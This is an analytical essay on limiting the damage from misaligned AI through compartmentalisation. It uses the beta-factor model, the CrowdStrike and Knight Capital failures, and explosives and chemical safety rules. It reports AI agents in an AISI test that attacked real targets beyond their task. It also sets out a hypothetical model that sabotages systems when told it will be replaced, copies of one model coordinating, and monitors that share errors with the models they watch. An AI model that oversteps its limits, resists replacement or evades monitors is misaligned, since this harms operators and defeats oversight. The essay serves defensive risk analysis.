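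The agents seem to have acted this way to complete their task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions can't fully explain the behavior. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told. AISI isn't sure when the main agent understood that its targets were real. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

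AISI groups its incident with others that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026. The incidents OpenAI reported included the exploitation of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

AISI is now introducing tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It argues that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Zero Energy could run without internet access because the task didn't require any. A system that orders spare parts for an electric utility has to contact suppliers, so its operator can restrict what it sends but can't cut it off.

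### How much a passed test is worth

Given the results of Zero Energy, a designer who relies on ordinary network security should assume that a model like GPT-6.2 Astra will break in if it has a day or two and nobody intervenes. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence than successful ones. If twelve in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures. At $168 per attack, that would cost about $50,000, which a large utility could easily afford.

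But the result would apply only to the model tested, with the budget and tools it had. GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy every time in November, but a company that had tested a similar network only with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, might have seen every attack fail and concluded that its boundaries were sound.

Statistics can't correct for a jump like that, and AISI's other measurements suggest more jumps are likely. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI took longer than one doubling time to build Zero Energy, and power grid equipment stays in service for decades.

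Restricting access to the best models gives operators only a little more time. On a set of 70 hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched a leading closed model from four months earlier. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that unaided attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer limited to a few closed models. Operators who rely on tests therefore have to repeat them with each new generation of models and be ready to rebuild any boundary that fails.

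Zero Energy ran on ordinary business software, so its results are not evidence against a one-way link or the verified separation of a kernel like seL4. A test range could include both kinds of boundary and start the attacker with full control of one side of each, but it would still test only the channels its builders had included.

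## Failures that strike many compartments at once

In most of the failures described so far, a worm, a stolen password or an overload moved from one compartment to the next. Compartments can also fail together because they contain the same fault, which engineers call common-mode failure. Even a perfect boundary cannot prevent this, because nothing needs to cross it. Common-mode failure threatens premise 4, that compartments do not fail together, and also premise 1 if many compartments run the same AI model.

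### The beta factor

Engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model, which K.N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures have a cause that strikes every component at once, and that the rest are independent. If n barriers each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

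βp + [(1 − β)p]^n

Suppose three barriers protect the controls of a power station, and each fails with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from shared causes that defeat all three (β = 0.1), those causes alone make total failure a thousand times as likely, with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand.

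| Barriers | Independent failures | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding barriers soon stops helping because the shared term, βp, doesn't depend on the number of barriers. A designer can reduce that term only by making failures rarer or by removing features the barriers share. Rausand and Lundteigen list software, hardware, maintenance staff, procedures and location among these features.

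A β of 0.1 is at the high end of normal practice. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a 37-question checklist that yields a β of 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process their readings. Critics find the scoring somewhat arbitrary. The model overstates the risk for large groups because it assumes that a shared cause always hits every member.

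The more serious problem for bounding damage is that β describes accidental failures. An opponent who knows of a flaw shared by all three barriers will use it every time, so β is effectively 1 and three barriers protect no better than one.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The software runs in the core of the operating system, so the fault crashed the whole machine, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff often had to repair the machines by hand, one at a time.

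A faulty CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million machines, as Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. An airline and a hospital that had never exchanged data could go down in the same hour because each had deliberately opened a connection to CrowdStrike to keep its defences current. NotPetya also arrived in a trusted update, but it then spread through each victim's network, whereas the CrowdStrike fault didn't spread at all.

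Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the outage's direct losses for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Insurance covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the total. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, published its figures five days after the event, so they are rough.

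The CrowdStrike outage crashed less than 1% of Windows computers, a smaller share than the 5% of nodes that Albert and colleagues could remove at random from a scale-free network with hardly any effect. But it disrupted one in four of the Fortune 500, including all of the airlines and about three-quarters of the top health care companies and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Microsoft's David Weston, quoted in Gately's *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (2024), attributed this to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises "that run many critical services". The fault was an accident, but it hit important machines almost as a targeted attack would, because their operators tend to buy the same specialized protection.

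### Outages at shared providers

Cloud providers guard against this danger by dividing their services into regions meant to fail separately. But on 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours. The website Downdetector received 7.8 million complaints, its most since an AWS outage in October 2025 (Gioino 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*).

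Microsoft traced the outage to a bug it had introduced in July on its network gateway servers. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the trouble spread worldwide when the safeguards meant to contain regional problems failed. *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage* (Greenbaum, 2026) adds that traffic overloaded some groups of servers and the failures cascaded to others. The common fault and the cascade made each other worse, since groups of servers that might have absorbed the extra traffic had the same bug.

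The outage also took down Defender and Intune, which companies use to protect and manage their computers. A barrier can fail for the same reason as the system it protects. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists police departments, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. If an AI system had got out of control that day, the developers and the authorities would have had to respond without some of their usual tools.

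A month earlier, an underground cable fault had cut the main power supply to one of Google's data centres in London. The outage disrupted services for about six hours at banks, courts, hospitals and thousands of businesses. HSBC and Lloyds, which both have ring-fenced retail banks, were among those affected. This financial separation did not protect them, because both relied on the same cloud region.

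Backups can themselves cause shared failures. On 13 November, more than 10,000 companies had trouble with Workday, which provides personnel and finance software. Kerravala attributes this to an unintended connection between Workday's disaster recovery systems and the databases they were supposed to back up.

Microsoft, the US air traffic control system, JPMorgan Chase and Apple all had large outages within a week. Senator Mark Warner blamed organizations for rushing to patch flaws, which AI tools now find faster than companies can fix. If he is right, the outages had a subtle common cause. Downdetector's research director thinks the timing was mostly a coincidence, and the usual rate of outages supports this view. Downdetector records slightly more than one large US outage a week. If outages occur independently at a rate of 1.1 or 1.2 a week, there should be one or two weeks a year with at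 least four.

Providers try to avoid common-mode failures by updating a few machines or regions at a time, so they can stop a bad update before it reaches the rest. This would probably have spared most of CrowdStrike's customers, because their machines crashed almost immediately. But staged updates aren't always enough. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident that ended on 1 October 2026, in which a security update, as it rolled out, overloaded the network gateway management service in one region after another.

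Staged updates also depend on faults appearing soon after installation. The bug behind the November outage had been in place since July. A misaligned AI model that behaved well until conditions suited it could pass every stage in the same way.

### What counts as one AI system

A bank, an electric utility and a software company may all use the same AI model. Whether premise 1 holds then depends on whether they share one AI system or have three separate ones.

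| Meaning of "one AI system" | Example | Where trouble can start | Whether boundaries help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running instance | The agent that schedules maintenance at one utility | One compartment | Yes |
| One set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Every customer's copy of that model | Every compartment that uses the model | Not if the fault is in the weights |
| One coordinated group | Agents, possibly running on different models, that share information and aims | Wherever the group has members | Yes, if they cut off communication |

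The argument for a ceiling on damage works best for a single instance. But developers train a model once and run many copies of it, so a flaw from training is in every copy from the start.

Copies of a model can cause the same harm in separate compartments without any contact. A model's response depends on its weights, its input and some randomness, so copies with the same weights tend to respond alike to similar input. Suppose training has left a model inclined to sabotage whatever it controls when its input includes news that its developer plans to replace it. If copies at a bank and a utility receive the same news, they would both act on the same day. Copies could even coordinate deliberately without communicating, because each could infer from its own decision what the others, which reason the same way, are likely to decide.

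Copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently because customers give them different instructions, data and tools. In AISI's incident of July 2026, 9 of 43 runs of the same model took unsanctioned actions. If ten copies each had an independent 21% chance of doing so, the chance of all ten misbehaving would be about one in six million. That calculation doesn't hold if a shared trigger affects all the copies, just as the one for the three barriers doesn't hold if their failures share a cause.

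This matters much more for the worst case than for the average. Suppose that in the country with ten compartments worth $10 billion each, an AI model has a 1% chance each year of destroying any compartment it runs. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, whether one model runs every compartment or each has its own. But the chance of losing everything in a given year is 1% if a single model fails everywhere at once, and practically zero if ten models fail independently.

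### When agents can communicate

Shared weights also change how harm spreads between agents that do communicate. In the earlier example of modules with 100 nodes, a link to another module had a 1% chance of transmitting an infection, and an average outbreak reached five modules. That calculation assumed that transmission across each link was independent. The assumption is doubtful if every node is a copy of the same AI agent and the infection is a message that can make an agent pursue harmful goals, because a message that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

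In the extreme case, 1% of such messages would work on every copy and 99% would never get past the first module. The average chance of transmission is still 1%. But one outbreak in a hundred now reaches practically the whole network, so the expected number of infected modules grows with its size:

| Modules in the network | Links succeed independently | Links all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|
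| 1,000 | 5 | about 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | about 10,000 |

A designer who measured the 1% in tests and assumed failures were independent would think the network was safe, but would underestimate the risk in the larger network by a factor of 2,000.

The damage also depends on which agents can communicate with each other. If all messages pass through one coordinating agent, a good filter there protects every compartment, but the coordinator can reach all of them if it goes wrong. This is the same arrangement, with the same weakness, as the star with a defended centre in the attack games. If agents exchange messages only with their neighbours, harm takes longer to reach distant compartments, which gives operators more time to notice it.

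The actual pattern of communication may differ from the intended one. In the July incident, a public website served as a hub for agents whose sandboxes were supposed to be separate.

### Errors that different models share

One remedy is to run different models in different compartments, but this works only if the models fail in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail differently, using two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

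| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Buying models from different companies helps a little. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a far larger effect. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often. Operators want the most accurate models, which also make the most similar mistakes.

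Models sold under different brand names can also be nearly identical. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A utility that bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

I would expect the figures to overstate the problem somewhat.

 

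Some wrong answers would tempt anyone. Some questions also have mistakes in the answer key, so two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same error. These mistakes would make accurate models in particular look more alike than they are. The 60% also doesn't measure how often a second model fails when the first does, so it isn't a beta factor. Wrong answers on exams are only indirect evidence about sabotage.

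A simulated job market gives more direct evidence about joint failure. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have received no interviews. Kim and colleagues found that about 20% received none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because sensible firms should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. Still, an applicant whom the models undervalued could not count on another firm to judge them differently.

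The same goes for using one AI model to monitor another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade each other's answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. An AI monitor is therefore a barrier with its own β, which is probably higher if it comes from the same developer as the system it watches.

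### What diversity buys

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance had made most of the world's computers vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. Spare computers protect against random faults, the report said, but are little help if an attack can reach them all. To increase diversity, it proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the report, but the argument doesn't depend on which company is dominant.

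A 50% limit still lets one flaw disable half of an industry. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model of interdependent networks, losing 39% of the nodes was enough to make the whole system fail. The limit also would not have applied to CrowdStrike's software, which was an addition to the operating system. A useful limit would have to cover every component that can stop a machine, and count the services that depend on each component instead of the machines that run it.

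Knight and Leveson ran the classic experiment on diversity, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately from the same specification and produced 27 versions. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

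Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line.

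The experiment's data also show a large benefit from diversity, although many people cite the experiment as evidence against it. An average version failed on about 700 of the million tests, while a majority vote of three randomly chosen versions fails on about 37, which is 19 times better. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have been more than 600 times better. For an engineer worried about accidents, a nineteenfold improvement may well justify the expense of developing three versions.

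An adversary would choose inputs deliberately rather than at random. If it found one of the two inputs that defeated eight versions, that input would defeat a majority of three randomly chosen versions about 20% of the time. An adversary that knew which three versions were in use could look for an input that defeats two of them. As with shuffle sharding, diversity reduces the average damage much more than the maximum.

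Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. The programs in their experiment were short, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when they must be extremely rare. A tester running one system would wait about 114,000 years on average to observe an event that happens once in a billion hours.

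Writing N different versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but language models have greatly reduced the cost, and people have begun to experiment with producing many versions, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, however, they may share more faults than the students' programs did. Using several models should help, but the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that it won't make the versions independent.

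For the country with ten compartments, the benefit of using different models looks like this:

| Different models | Chance of some loss in a year | Usual loss | Chance of losing everything, independent models | The same if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $100 billion | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 4.9% | $20 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | $10 billion | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.1% |

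The second and third columns assume independent models. The expected loss is $1 billion a year in every row. If the models share a tenth of their failures, a second model removes nearly nine-tenths of the risk of total loss. The next eight barely reduce that risk further, but they make the usual loss much smaller. Adding models can't reduce the 0.1% to zero, so diversity makes the worst case less likely but doesn't limit how large the loss can be.

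Using different models in different compartments also has drawbacks. Some compartments have to use a model that isn't the best available. Each model needs its own safety tests, and staff have to learn its weaknesses. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it adds complexity and makes maintenance mistakes more likely. Every additional supplier is also another organization whose updates an attacker could corrupt.

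Two unrelated models would be a sensible minimum for infrastructure that must not fail all at once. A regulator could require that no single model, together with the versions customers have adapted from it, control more than a fixed share of a country's power stations or payment systems. That would restore a version of premise 1 in which one model controls at most that share, instead of a single compartment. Enforcing the limit would require a record of which model runs where and how the models are related, and developers don't always disclose this information.

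Using ten models instead of one also raises the chance that at least one compartment fails in a given year, from 1% to almost 10%. That is a good trade if society can absorb the loss of any one compartment. But if each compartment were a laboratory able to make a transmissible pathogen, a single failure could be catastrophic, and using ten different models would make a catastrophe almost ten times as likely.

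## How much harm one compartment can hold

In the earlier example, a country had ten compartments worth $10 billion each, and no compartment could cause a loss greater than its own value. Real compartments can cause far more damage than they are worth. A small pesticide plant can poison the city around it, so its compartment has to include everyone downwind. If one of the ten compartments could cause $500 billion of harm, the country could lose up to $500 billion even with perfect boundaries, however safe the other nine are. Premise 5, that the worst loss inside one compartment is tolerable, therefore has to hold for the most dangerous compartment.

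### Explosives and distance

People who store explosives have long limited what a building holds as well as how strong its walls are. Britain has regulated the location of explosives stores since at least 1719, according to Hopler (2007), in *The American Table of Distances*. An explosion in 1864 caused death and destruction as far as ten miles away, which led to the Explosives Act of 1875. Modern rules use the formula

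D = K × Q^(1/3)

Here D is the required distance in metres, Q is the quantity of explosive in kilograms, and K depends on how much damage the regulator will accept. The formula uses a cube root because a blast spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. Using eight times as much explosive therefore only doubles the distance at which the blast produces a given pressure.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *DSA 03.OME Part 2 (JSP 482)* (2019) gives several values of K, along with the damage to expect at each distance:

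| K | Distance for 8,000 kg | Distance for 1,000 kg | What may stand there | Expected damage to ordinary buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.4 | 888 m | 444 m | Hospitals, large offices | Superficial |
| 22.2 | 444 m | 222 m | Homes | Minor, with injuries mainly from glass and debris |
| 14.8 | 296 m | 148 m | Smaller public roads | Repairs cost about 10% of the building |
| 8.0 | 160 m | 80 m | Buildings where staff process explosives | Repairs cost over 30% |

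Splitting a store of 8,000 kg into eight stores of 1,000 kg therefore halves the required distance to the nearest home, from 444 to 222 metres. If the eight stores are 36 metres apart, with earth banks to stop flying fragments, an explosion in one is unlikely to set off another store directly. Arranged in two rows of four, they need about 22 hectares free of homes, compared with 62 for the single store.

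This saving is only justified if the stores don't explode together. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025) lets the owner count only the most demanding stack if the barriers between stacks follow an approved design or are supported by test data. Otherwise the owner has to add up all the stacks. A regulator of AI systems could likewise treat everything a system might reach as one compartment until the operator shows otherwise.

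Under the US rules, the blasts from two 1,000 kg stacks can merge into one if they go off within about a twentieth of a second of each other. A fire would usually take longer than that to spread from store to store, but a saboteur could set off all eight at once. Homes 222 metres away would then be hit by the blast from 8,000 kg at half the safe distance, and repairs would cost roughly 10% to 20% of a building's value. The safe distance from a site that an adversary could sabotage is therefore still 444 metres, and the only way to shorten it is to keep less explosive there.

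The formula can't determine how much damage is tolerable. For homes near a store of this size, the US equivalent of K is 15.9, which would allow them 317 metres from 8,000 kg instead of 444. At 317 metres, even a small window facing the blast has an 85% chance of breaking. Premise 5 needs a similar decision about what society will accept, which engineers can't make alone.

### Chemicals that nobody stores

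In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to the engineering magazine CEP (2012), he suggested eliminating hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems to manage them. Three years earlier, a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had exploded and killed 28 people. The leak was large because the process converted only 6% of the material on each pass, so the plant had to recycle the other 94%.

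The worst accident in the industry's history followed in 1984 at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes how water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and started a reaction that heated it. More than 40 tons escaped, and reportedly killed close to 3,800 people immediately. The plant had four defences against such a release:

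- The refrigeration that should have slowed the reaction was in use elsewhere in the plant.
- The scrubber that should have neutralized the vapour wasn't running.
- The flare tower that should have burned it was out of service for maintenance.
- The water curtain was corroded and too small for a release of this size.

Poor management and maintenance had weakened all of the defences, a common-mode failure. But the plant didn't need to hold so much methyl isocyanate, an intermediate it made only to turn into pesticide. In Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009), Kletz calls storing it convenient but nonessential. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe.

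The amount of material a plant holds is the rate of use multiplied by how long the material stays there before use. A process that uses 500 kg an hour and keeps three days' supply holds 36,000 kg. If the same material spends only 30 seconds in a pipe before use, the plant holds about 4 kg. But with so little in stock, any interruption upstream stops everything downstream. Small power grids without shared reserves also run short more easily.

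Many companies cut or eliminated such stocks within a year of Bhopal, according to Kletz, but not all did. According to the US National Academies, an explosion at a West Virginia plant in August 2008 threw debris against a tank about 70 feet away that held about 6.8 tons of methyl isocyanate. A steel blast mat protected the tank.

For an AI system, the equivalent of a stored chemical is access it holds but rarely uses. An agent that schedules repairs at 500 substations might keep the passwords to all 500 all year. If it instead received access to each substation only for the duration of a job, and worked on ten at a time, it could misuse at most ten at once. However, the program that grants access would hold the passwords to all 500. Someone would have to guard that program and check that the agent's requests match real jobs. Otherwise, the agent could request access to one substation after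 another.

Putting less in a compartment also doesn't reduce how much other people depend on it. Kletz mentions that an explosion at a single plant in Longford left the Australian state of Victoria without natural gas for two weeks in 1998.

### The trading limit that stopped nothing

Money is easier to limit than chemicals, because a computer can check every transaction before it happens. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. It requires controls reasonably designed to block:

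- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders whose price or size looks wrong, and orders that look like duplicates.

The broker's chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at a broker that broke this rule. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million through its own software:

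1. A technician had installed new trading code on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
2. The new code reused a marker that had once activated the old code. When customers' orders arrived with that marker, the eighth server ran the old code.
3. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades. The old code therefore couldn't tell when it had filled an order, and kept sending more.
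4. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. They then ran the old code too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. The main monitoring tool relied on staff to notice a problem, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, since it already had them for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

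A working $2 million limit on the account would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Knight's position grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so the account would have reached the limit in about one second. The final loss was about 7% of the position, and 7% of $2 million is $140,000. Even a $100 million limit for the whole firm would have reduced the loss to about $7 million. To work at this speed, a control has to count orders that the broker has sent but the exchange hasn't yet filled. Knight's position limits didn't count these orders. A control that reacted ten seconds late would have let through another $25 million of trades.

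A broker needs to limit a misaligned AI system's total losses as well as the size of its position. Suppose the system can hold up to $2 million and deliberately buys high and sells low, losing 0.5%, or $10,000, on each round trip. At one round trip a second, it would lose $27 million in 45 minutes without ever holding more than $2 million. The broker also has to keep both limits where the system can't change them. A system with accounts at twenty brokers could use up the limits at all twenty, unless someone counted its combined positions and losses against shared limits.

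These limits cover only the broker's own losses. Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. Smaller trades would have moved prices less, but no one could work out exactly how much less from a rule about Knight's capital.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm had reviewed its own controls and concluded that they complied. A regulator that wants to rely on such limits would do better to test them than to accept a firm's review, by sending orders that should trigger the limits and checking that trading stops.

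### Limits that software can't override

The worst outcome at a power station or chemical works is usually physical, so engineers can sometimes build a limit on the damage into the equipment. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) reports that researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, after years of finding and fixing flaws in energy systems, decided that patching every flaw was impossible and that operators needed a physical backstop. The method they developed is the basis for Steffenson's proposal to make catastrophic failures impossible to trigger digitally.

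Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, begin by assuming that the adversary already has every password, physical access to the equipment and a thorough understanding of it. The method therefore doesn't need premise 3, that boundaries hold under attack. It also suits a misaligned AI system, which may have received its access legitimately. It has four phases:

1. The operator lists the physical events that would be catastrophic and that someone could cause through computers, then ranks them by severity. A threshold might be an outage that costs more than $1 million to recover from.
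2. The team maps the systems, suppliers and people involved in each event.
3. It works out how an adversary would cause the event, including where the adversary would need to be and what it would need to know.
4. It changes the equipment or the process so that nobody can cause the event through computers. If that isn't practical, it looks for ways to detect an attack, contain it or recover faster.

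In the laboratory's guide to the fourth phase, Miller and Freeman (2020) give the example of a storage tank whose pump is controlled by a computer. If overfilling the tank would be catastrophic, the operator can install a separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. An AI system controlling the computer could report a false level and keep the pump running, but the rising liquid would still trip the switch. The switch doesn't receive messages, so the AI system couldn't signal it to turn the pump back on.

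An electronic safety system is a weaker safeguard. Safety assessments usually treat it as independent of the main controls, but staff may configure both from the same laptop, so one intruder could disable both. Operators also can't rely on antivirus software to stop such an attack. Control Global's *Engineering and network security* cites the Aurora attack, which manipulates a generator through its legitimate controls and may involve no malware.

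Sometimes the best protection is to remove a function. Freeman and colleagues imagine a worm that spreads between smart electricity meters and uses their remote disconnection function to cut off customers. If the meters lacked that function, no program could black out a city through them, but the utility would have to pay every year to send people out to disconnect customers.

According to Oberhaus, the laboratory has carried out more than 35 training and security engagements using the method with large US utilities and defence installations. At one gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline, it identified a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection. Oberhaus, who writes for the laboratory, gives no figures for how much this work reduced the worst possible loss. *Consequence and INL's CCE* (2021), a critical review, considers the method most useful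 to organizations new to industrial security and recommends that more experienced ones reduce consequences more directly.

Each physical limit also rules out only the event it was built for. The float switch prevents an overflow, but the AI system could still empty the tank, or trip the switch on purpose to interrupt supply. If a plant has a mechanical limit for every event on its engineers' list, those limits bound the damage from the listed events but not from any the engineers didn't think of. Listing every event is easier for a tank than for a computer network, because only a few things can happen to a tank.

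### When the quantity hardly matters

Limits on contents work well when harm grows with quantity. Some of the worst harms don't, as a comparison of what happens when an operator cuts different things to an eighth shows:

| What the operator cuts to an eighth | Effect |
|---|---|
| Explosives in a store | The safe distance halves |
| Money an AI system can lose | The largest loss falls to an eighth |
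| People infected at the start of an outbreak | The outbreak reaches the same size about three generations of infection later |
| Copies of dangerous instructions | None, if one complete copy remains |
| People an AI system can talk to | Harm becomes less likely, but the worst case may not change |

If each infected person infects two others on average, one infection becomes two, then four, then eight. Starting with one infected person instead of eight therefore delays an outbreak by only three generations, or about two weeks if each generation takes five days. About one in five outbreaks that begin with a single person die out by chance, so a small start helps a little. If the outbreak doesn't die out, the total number of infections depends on the population and its response. The laboratory's firewalls and power supply don't affect that number, because the pathogen spreads between people.

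Kletz's rule still applies, but only in its strictest form. A laboratory can't release a transmissible pathogen if it has none and no means of making one, but halving an existing stock does almost nothing to limit the harm.

Dangerous knowledge is even harder to confine, because it takes up little space. If an operator limited an AI system to sending out one megabyte of data a day, stealing a terabyte of model weights would take more than 2,700 years. But a hundred pages of plain text, about 0.3 megabytes, would get out in around seven hours. Once other people have copies of the text, nobody can recall them all.

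Removing dangerous material from an AI system's files and training data is the nearest equivalent to not storing a hazardous chemical. It works less well as systems become more capable, because they may be able to work out what their developers removed.

If a system can persuade people, its compartment extends to whatever they control. The system that sets the temperature of an office building seemed harmless earlier because the worst it could do was heat the building badly. If it can also write to the tenants, and one of them works in the control room of a power company, its worst case might include a blackout. Restricting it to a hundred messages a day makes this less likely, but one message to the right person may be enough. In AISI's incident of July 2026, a person's refusal kept the malicious code out of the open-source project.

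The best way to limit the harm an AI system can do through persuasion is often to restrict what the people it persuades can do at work. A float switch cuts off the pump whether the command came from a program or from an employee it deceived, although an employee can also disconnect the switch. A trading limit that no single employee can raise stops a persuaded trader as well as a faulty server. These limits don't help if people cause harm through ordinary decisions, such as withdrawing their savings because of a false rumour or voting for a disastrous policy.

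None of these harms depends on a cascade through infrastructure. An outbreak spreads through human contact, knowledge through copying, and persuasion through people's decisions. Dividing the power grid or the Internet into compartments may slow some of these harms, but it can't limit the total damage. A damage bound could therefore cover AI systems that run pumps, trade within fixed limits or control heating without being able to contact anyone, but not a system that runs a laboratory capable of making a transmissible pathogen.

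## Boundaries that only buy time

AI systems have already broken into well-defended networks, so premise 3, that boundaries hold under attack, may be too strong. A weaker version requires only that each boundary hold until someone notices the intruder and isolates the part it has reached. Compartments could then work like safes, which testing laboratories rate by how many minutes they resist an expert with power tools. A 30-minute safe is good enough if the police arrive in 20.

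### Crossing, detection and isolation

Let c be the time an intruder needs to cross one boundary, d the time from its entry until the defenders detect it, and i the time they then need to isolate it. If the intruder crosses one boundary after another,

compartments reached = 1 + (d + i)/c, with the fraction rounded down

Suppose isolation comes 72 hours after entry. An intruder that takes 15 hours to cross each boundary will have reached five compartments, including the one it entered. One that takes 5 hours will have reached fifteen. If isolation comes within an hour, either intruder reaches only the first compartment.

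| Time from entry to isolation | Compartments reached at 15 hours a crossing | At 5 hours a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 2 | 5 |
| 72 hours | 5 | 15 |
| 14 days | 23 | 68 |

These crossing times are illustrative. They are close to GPT-6.2 Astra's median and fastest times for taking over Zero Energy, but Zero Energy was a whole network that nobody was defending, and these times are for crossing one boundary. The formula may also be too favorable to the defender, because an AI system that copies itself can attack from every compartment it holds. If each attack opens one new compartment, the total doubles with every crossing time, so a system that starts with one compartment holds 16 after four crossing times and more than 16,000 after fourteen.

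Only the ratio of response time (d + i) to crossing time (c) matters, so halving the response time helps as much as doubling the crossing time. Reducing response time is usually the better option because defenders have some control over it, while crossing time also depends on the attacker and may fall with the next AI model. The greatest benefit comes from responding in less time than a single crossing takes, because the intruder then never leaves its first compartment.

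Detection usually matters far more to the response time than isolation does. If detection takes 71 of the 72 hours, isolating compartments instantly would not help in this example, because the intruder would still reach five compartments at the slower speed and fifteen at the faster one.

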